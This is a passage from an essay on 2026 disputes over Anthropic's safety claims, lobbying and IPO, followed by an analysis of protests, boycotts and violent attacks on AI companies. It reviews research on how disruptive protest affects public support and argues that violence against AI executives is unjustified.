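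The word "safe" is also unclear here. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This compares Anthropic with other labs, and may well be true. The signatories make an absolute claim but do not define a safe AI company. If such a company has to know how to control superintelligence, no lab qualifies, and Anthropic's own Evan Hubinger had already said that Anthropic had no plan for that.

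### State and federal bills

CAIS also accuses Anthropic of working to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic did oppose important parts of California's SB 1047 in 2024, including enforcement before any harm had occurred, though it later supported the state's SB 53. The case of New York's RAISE Act is less clear. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, but said Anthropic had not taken a position.

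The strongest evidence for the lobbying charge is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, which reached the press in October 2026. The bill would have replaced much state law on AI safety with national rules. Calvin objected that states might lose the power to block dangerous AI, while the federal government would face an enormously high bar for doing so. Mowshowitz thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

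Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted Congress to override state law only in return for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz reproduces his defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would have let states keep their rules on whistleblowers and child protection, and people could still have sued under state common law. It was also meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator supported the request. Cimino accepted that the draft could be better and promised to reword it so that states kept a larger role.

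An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). This is true but does not answer the charge, because a company can sincerely want a law and still try to remove the parts that would burden it most. The drafts and letters show what Anthropic asked for, but they cannot show whether it was protecting itself or thought the stricter rules were bad.

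### Power, and what happens in private

Anthropic's founders do have a lot of power over their company. The seven of them jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, however many shares Anthropic later issues. A trust that owns no shares elects four of the seven directors, but Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Business Times reports that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls the design "deviously self-serving".

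Control by founders is common in technology. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 14% of Meta and casts about 61% of the votes. At Anthropic, founder control also allowed Amodei to refuse the Pentagon without worrying that shareholders would replace him. The arrangement protects whatever the founders want to do, so outsiders' views of it will depend on how much they trust the founders. It is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic is trying to gain power over anyone except its shareholders.

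Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of systems that could cause extinction, but "in private, they are pedal to the metal" on recursive self-improvement and boast about it to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus, so anyone can read what it told investors. Outsiders can't see how its leaders talk in meetings, and people who have been inside describe them differently. Coxon said that lab executives sounded more worried in private than in the press. He and Tegmark could both be right, since a frightened person may also hurry, but readers can't find out. Evaluators working inside the company could at least check whether it delays anything.

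### Those who did not sign

Nathan Lambert, who founded Trillium Labs and campaigns for models that anyone can download, agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that "Anthropic is power seeking" and does not acknowledge the risks this creates. But he found the statement "too strong for my taste" and did not sign, Dellinger reports. Marcus signed but added that his concerns were not limited to Anthropic.

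Hendrycks wrote that "numerous" AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the groups that are supposed to hold it accountable.

He named none of them, presumably to protect them, so nobody can check his claim. He also has an interest in explaining why the list was not longer. A group that dislikes the wording might tell an organiser that it agrees but cannot sign, just to refuse politely. The claim could also be true even if Anthropic threatened none of the groups.

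The worry about money is still plausible. Many of Anthropic's employees and early backers give to AI safety, and the share sale made them much richer. One is Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, whose stake the New York Times expected to be worth billions. But he has written that Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control, according to the article that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, so he seems unlikely to punish a charity for saying something similar. Groups that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff may have more reason to be careful.

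The Dossier, which opposes both Anthropic and AI regulation, objects that CAIS, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are in no position to condemn an attempt to amass power. MIRI's proposed treaty, for example, would move AI chips into registered facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

This is a fair point about those groups, since enforcing a halt would give governments considerable power over computing. But it does not make the charge against Anthropic false. A treaty that binds every developer also differs from one company's lead over the others, because voters can remove a government that misuses the treaty. And the objection does not apply to Verdon, who wants neither such a treaty nor such a lead.

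### A coalition with no common remedy

The phrase "lobbied for self-serving regulation" let people with opposite complaints sign the same text. Verdon fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to shut out competitors, while CAIS complains that Anthropic weakened safety rules. If asked to amend Anthropic's draft bill, Verdon would presumably remove requirements and Hendrycks would add them.

Breadth alone does not cause this problem. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon have little in common, but both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which asked for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it. The MisAnthropic Statement asks people only to "reject" what Anthropic is doing. An investor might take this to mean not buying the shares, as Tegmark urged. An engineer might decide not to work there, and a customer might switch to ChatGPT and so pay another company in the same race.

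Dellinger thinks the organisers kept the text vague so that almost anyone could sign, and that some signatures need a caveat. One of his examples is Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and left in August 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has leased computing power to Anthropic in deals worth up to $120.5 billion. If Babuschkin still has a stake, it is unclear which way this would bias him, because xAI competes with Anthropic but SpaceX would lose an enormous customer if Anthropic shrank.

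A varied list does make the complaint harder to dismiss. Anthropic can say that PauseAI would object to any frontier lab, but it cannot say this about Verdon or Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf. Agreement between people with such different aims is some evidence that the company's behaviour is the problem, although it would be stronger evidence if they all objected to the same behaviour.

### Whether it punishes candour

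A company that says its product might kill people and sells it anyway can end the charge of hypocrisy by either no longer building the product or no longer talking about the danger. The second is much cheaper. Nobody organised ninety people against Meta, whose leaders have promised far less about safety than Anthropic's have.

Suppose that a lab loses 10 points of reputation when it admits a problem and 30 when it is caught hiding one. If outsiders would discover half of all hidden problems, the lab loses 15 points on average by hiding one, so it does better to admit it. But if critics go hardest after labs that admit problems, and the loss from an admission rises to 20 points, the lab does better to hide them. It would then admit problems only if outsiders could find more than two-thirds of the hidden ones. Critics who attack a candid lab should therefore also push for evaluators and whistleblower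 protection at every lab, because these raise the average loss from hiding a problem.

Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, shows how the hypocrisy charge can be used to discourage warnings about AI. Writing a week after the share sale, he accused Anthropic of warning about doom while selling frontier models and revising its safety commitments. The signatories could have written much of this, but Wilcox opposes the rules that most of them want. He concluded that Anthropic "has no business lecturing America", and a company that took his advice would stop warning people.

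There is little sign so far that lab leaders have gone quiet. Four days after the statement appeared, Meta's Alexandr Wang said it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence. Amodei kept writing too. When Axios reported later that month on a view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, he replied that AI must be "governed by a legitimate, democratic process", according to Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. But this evidence covers only two people over a couple of weeks, and anyone who decided to say less would be hard to notice.

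Anthropic's candour also had limits before the campaign. Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews about extinction with lab employees, most of whom had already left. thezvi thinks current staff stayed out mainly because of cultural pressure, and sometimes because they didn't get permission. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic once put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was publicly criticised for a similar practice. Anthropic's leaders talk freely about the dangers of AI in general, but have been less open about complaints against the company.

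Anthropic's reputation for safety is the best reason for criticising the company. That reputation helped it attract Moskovitz's money, helps it recruit researchers who would not work for an ordinary AI company, and gives Amodei a hearing in Congress. If nobody compares the reputation with what the company does, Anthropic can keep these benefits while dropping the promises that earned them. Rivals would then learn that they need only sound careful. Testing the claims of the most trusted lab is also more useful than testing those of a lab nobody trusts, because more people rely on what the trusted lab says.

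The signatories had good reason to criticise Anthropic but chose a poor way to do it. Calvin's list of specific complaints got a long answer from Amodei, and objections to the draft bill led to a promise to change it. The MisAnthropic Statement got no such answer or promise in its first days, and Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about it. The signatories could have asked whether Anthropic would delay its next model if OpenAI refused to slow down. Verdon might not have signed a statement that asked this, but Amodei would have found it harder to ignore.

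### The share sale

Anthropic went ahead with the sale on the evening of the 18th, hours after the statement appeared. According to Mint, it raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Roberts, in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*, gives a rougher figure of about $100 billion for some 6% of the company. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Its value ranged between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion over the first two days, and Roberts saw no reason for the swing except investors' changing enthusiasm. By the following week the shares had fallen from their opening-day high.

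None of this shows whether the statement deterred anyone from buying shares. Investors had already ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, so the company could have lost many buyers and still sold everything. A campaign to reduce the amount raised would have needed to start weeks earlier, when the prospectus came out and investors were still deciding. The day before trading began was a better time to get journalists' attention, and several wrote about the statement, though their reports do not mention a response from any official.

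## Protests, boycotts and attacks on AI companies

Most people who signed a statement against Anthropic sacrificed very little by doing so. Other opponents of the labs have blocked office doors, held hunger strikes lasting weeks and cancelled their subscriptions. Prosecutors say that one man tried to kill Sam Altman.

### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, naming it after the pause letter of that March. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, is now the group's largest funder. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Both groups want governments to halt frontier AI development, and both reject breaking the law.

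In June 2025, PauseAI supporters held a small protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, where they staged a mock trial. They accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report. The complaint was unusually specific, and anyone could check the dates. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter with the same accusation.

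Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until they pushed for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested several of them in February 2025. That November a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. In December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

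Blocking an office door does not slow the training of a model, because the computers are in data centres elsewhere. A blockade can therefore work only through the attention it attracts, so it matters what people think when they see it.

Reichstadter also began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in early September 2025 that lasted about a month. He wanted the company to stop racing towards AGI. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi ended his after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet ended his after a little more than two weeks.

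The London strikers asked for much less than Reichstadter did. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did too. The promise would have required little of DeepMind unless the others agreed, and campaigners could have cited it when they approached the next lab. All three men ended their strikes without getting what they asked for.

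A hunger strike is a costly signal that directly harms nobody except the striker, but it may encourage frightened people to injure themselves.

### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign, asks people to delete ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) attributes the campaign's growth to worry about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Supporters also object to Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a fund that supports Donald Trump and to OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

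The campaign has claimed more than 1.2 million participants, or about 0.4% of the 300 million people who were using ChatGPT every week at the end of 2024. If all the participants had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $288 million a year, but most people use the free version. Losing a free user may even save the company money, since answering questions takes computing power.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman defends boycotting a single company by pointing to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which targeted one bus company in one city. But Black passengers made up about three-quarters of that company's riders, so it depended heavily on them. The passengers also had a lawsuit, and a court ruling ended segregation on the buses.

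Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini punishes OpenAI for its politics but does nothing to slow AI down. Gary Marcus's boycott suits that aim better because it covers more than one lab. Marcus (2026) argued for it in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the labs were knowingly doing something irreversible and incredibly dangerous "without public consent" and were already causing harm. He added that they had no serious plan for reducing the risks, and that the government was too close to the industry to have one either.

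In June, Marcus dismissed the labs' talk of a slowdown as marketing, Daily Sabah reported, and in September he still thought some of the warnings might be marketing. His position is consistent, because a company can exaggerate a danger and also be reckless about the part that is real.

The computer scientist Cal Newport supports Marcus's boycott, although he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents, which developers give hacking tools, build on models with the safeguards removed, and let run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop this work with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". That seems too optimistic for Anthropic, which has told investors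 that its future depends on AI systems that do long stretches of research by themselves. If he is wrong, a boycott would have to be very large to make stopping cheaper than continuing.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. No attack on OpenAI followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

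Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police reportedly found him carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" that called for killing AI executives and their investors. He also wrote about "our impending extinction", according to court documents described by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026).

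None of this has yet been proved at trial. Rodriguez reported for Newsday that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that she said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, and that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

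People can easily mistake other incidents for part of a campaign. Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's home. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, but gives no motive and no connection with AI protest. In December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking, after the chatbot's answers annoyed him.

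The protest groups condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. It also admits that after the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

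Stop AI says that he joined its forum too and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

### What disruption does to a cause

There seems to be no published experiment on how protests against AI companies affect public opinion. The best evidence comes from other movements, and at first it appears to conflict.

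Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), three of them preregistered. Participants recruited online learned about either a moderate or an extreme protest, for movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The researchers defined extreme protests as those that were harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less if its protest was extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. The result hardly depended on their politics or their earlier views on the issue. Participants considered the extreme protests immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and saw them less as people like themselves.

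*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and demands of a second group in the same movement. The moderate group got more support when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. It seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

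In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and halted traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on public opinion in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, using YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 British people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not change overall.

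| Study | Method | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues (2020) | Six online experiments | Extreme protest lowered support for the group using it, and usually for its cause |
| Simpson and colleagues (2022) | Two online experiments, 2,772 people | A group's radical tactics raised support for a moderate group |
| Ostarek and colleagues (2024) | Survey of 1,415 people before and after a real protest | Support for a moderate group rose by 2.6 percentage points |

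The British survey had no control group, and the United Nations held its annual climate summit during the same weeks. People who followed the news closely might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and, because of the summit, also come to support Friends of the Earth more. The online experiments don't have this problem, but their participants read a short description of a protest rather than being delayed by one.

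The results are compatible because they concern different groups. A driver stuck behind a blockade may decide that the radical protesters are awful, and so think better of a moderate organisation that only writes letters. Neither reaction shows whether the driver will vote for the policy that both groups want. The evidence on that is less encouraging for radicals, because support for the cause usually fell in the first set of experiments and support for climate policy stayed the same in the British survey.

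The comparison can help moderates only if people can tell them apart from the radicals. Participants in the experiments read about two clearly distinct groups, and most British people had known Friends of the Earth for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new and have confusingly similar names. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore was on her way to a lawful demonstration in Washington when journalists asked her about a man who had never been a member of her organisation. A blockade could therefore easily make PauseAI look more extreme instead of more reasonable, so PauseAI was probably wise to expel Stop AI's founders and say so openly.

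It is also unclear which moderates would benefit. A commuter who finds Stop AI ridiculous might turn to PauseAI, or might support Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside the labs. Stop AI could therefore make the labs look sensible, even though it regards their commitments as empty.

None of this makes violence a useful tactic. The experiments involved no danger to anyone and no prosecutors. After the attack on Altman's home, the United States Attorney said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy by force. A domestic terrorism investigation can reach people who had nothing to do with the crime.

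Evidence from real elections also suggests that violence can do serious political harm to a cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared American counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s with similar counties that were not. Nonviolent protests increased the Democratic share of the white vote, and violent ones reduced it. To separate the effect of violence from its causes, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, which kept people off the streets after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Riots are very different from an attack on one man's house, but both could politically harm people who had done nothing violent.

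### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone can make an argument for almost any crime. Lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a billion would save about eight of the 8.2 billion people alive, on average, so a murder that achieved this would seem to save more lives than it took. The same reasoning could be used to excuse theft, torture or a bombing, because the harm from any of them is small compared with the death of everyone.

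This argument assumes that violence would reduce the risk, but the beliefs of the people giving the warnings imply the opposite. An attack on one executive leaves his company with its models, staff and investors, and leaves every rival free to continue. Yudkowsky believes that only laws and treaties binding every developer could prevent extinction, and these need the cooperation of legislators, foreign governments and worried lab employees. Such people will avoid a movement they associate with murder. Frightened labs would also become more secretive and harder to inspect. If an attack raised the risk of extinction by even one in a billion, that would add eight expected deaths by the same arithmetic.

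Scott Alexander ruled out violence for much the same reason in 2022. But if the only argument against violence is its consequences, someone can still decide that his own plan is the exception. People who are desperate or ill are especially bad at judging this, which is a good reason to treat the rule against killing as absolute, however high the stakes seem.

Critics often cite a 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky said governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce a treaty against a country that broke it. That policy is dangerous because it could start a war, but proposing it is not a call for private violence, just as supporting armed police is not a call for vigilantes. Still, a reader who remembers only that bombing a data centre might be right could wrongly conclude that private attacks are justified.

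Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the warnings themselves. She told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thinks the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He advises engaging with critics of AI because ignoring them breeds resentment.

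PauseAI argues in its own defence that without peaceful movements, frightened people would still exist but would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

One case cannot settle this. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama had absorbed the warnings, which fits Weiss-Blatt's account. But according to KRDO, he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, so he had a model for such an attack that had nothing to do with AI. And if his lawyer is right that he was in acute psychosis, he might have become dangerous over some other subject. The case doesn't support PauseAI's theory either, because he had access to two peaceful groups that discouraged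 talk of violence, and neither gave him enough of an alternative.

Nearly everyone who hears that AI might kill them does nothing violent, so any effect of the warnings on a single person must be tiny, but it could still matter with a large enough audience. If a warning moved one reader in 50 million to attack someone, a post that 100 million people read would lead to two attacks, and no survey would detect the cause.

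This is a reason for care, but it does not show that the warnings are false or that people should stop giving them. A scientist who discovers that a popular medicine is deadly should say so, even though a bereaved relative might attack the manufacturer. The labs' leaders are also poorly placed to blame their critics, because they have issued many of the same warnings themselves. After the attack, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Thubron reports.

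San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is reasonable advice if it applies to how people describe the danger and not to whether they may mention it. For example, Evan Hubinger warned of an accident in which AI could kill everyone, but Newport's headline presented this as a threat by Anthropic to kill billions. Most people think they may use force against someone who is about to kill them, so a reader who took the headline literally might see violence as self-defence. Newport himself asked only for a boycott and action by Congress.

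People who warn about extinction can avoid encouraging violence by criticising the decisions of companies and governments rather than calling individual engineers or executives murderers. They should also give a probability if they have one, such as "more than 10% within a decade", because a reader who hears that death is certain and close may feel he has nothing to lose. Those who think extinction is nearly certain should not pretend otherwise, but they can say what would change the outcome and how an ordinary person could help, for example by supporting a particular bill.

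Condemning violence is necessary, but it may not persuade a reader who already thinks the stakes outweigh every rule. That reader also needs to know why an attack would make a treaty less likely. The warning itself should explain this, because someone who is frightened is unlikely to look up a campaign group's code of conduct.
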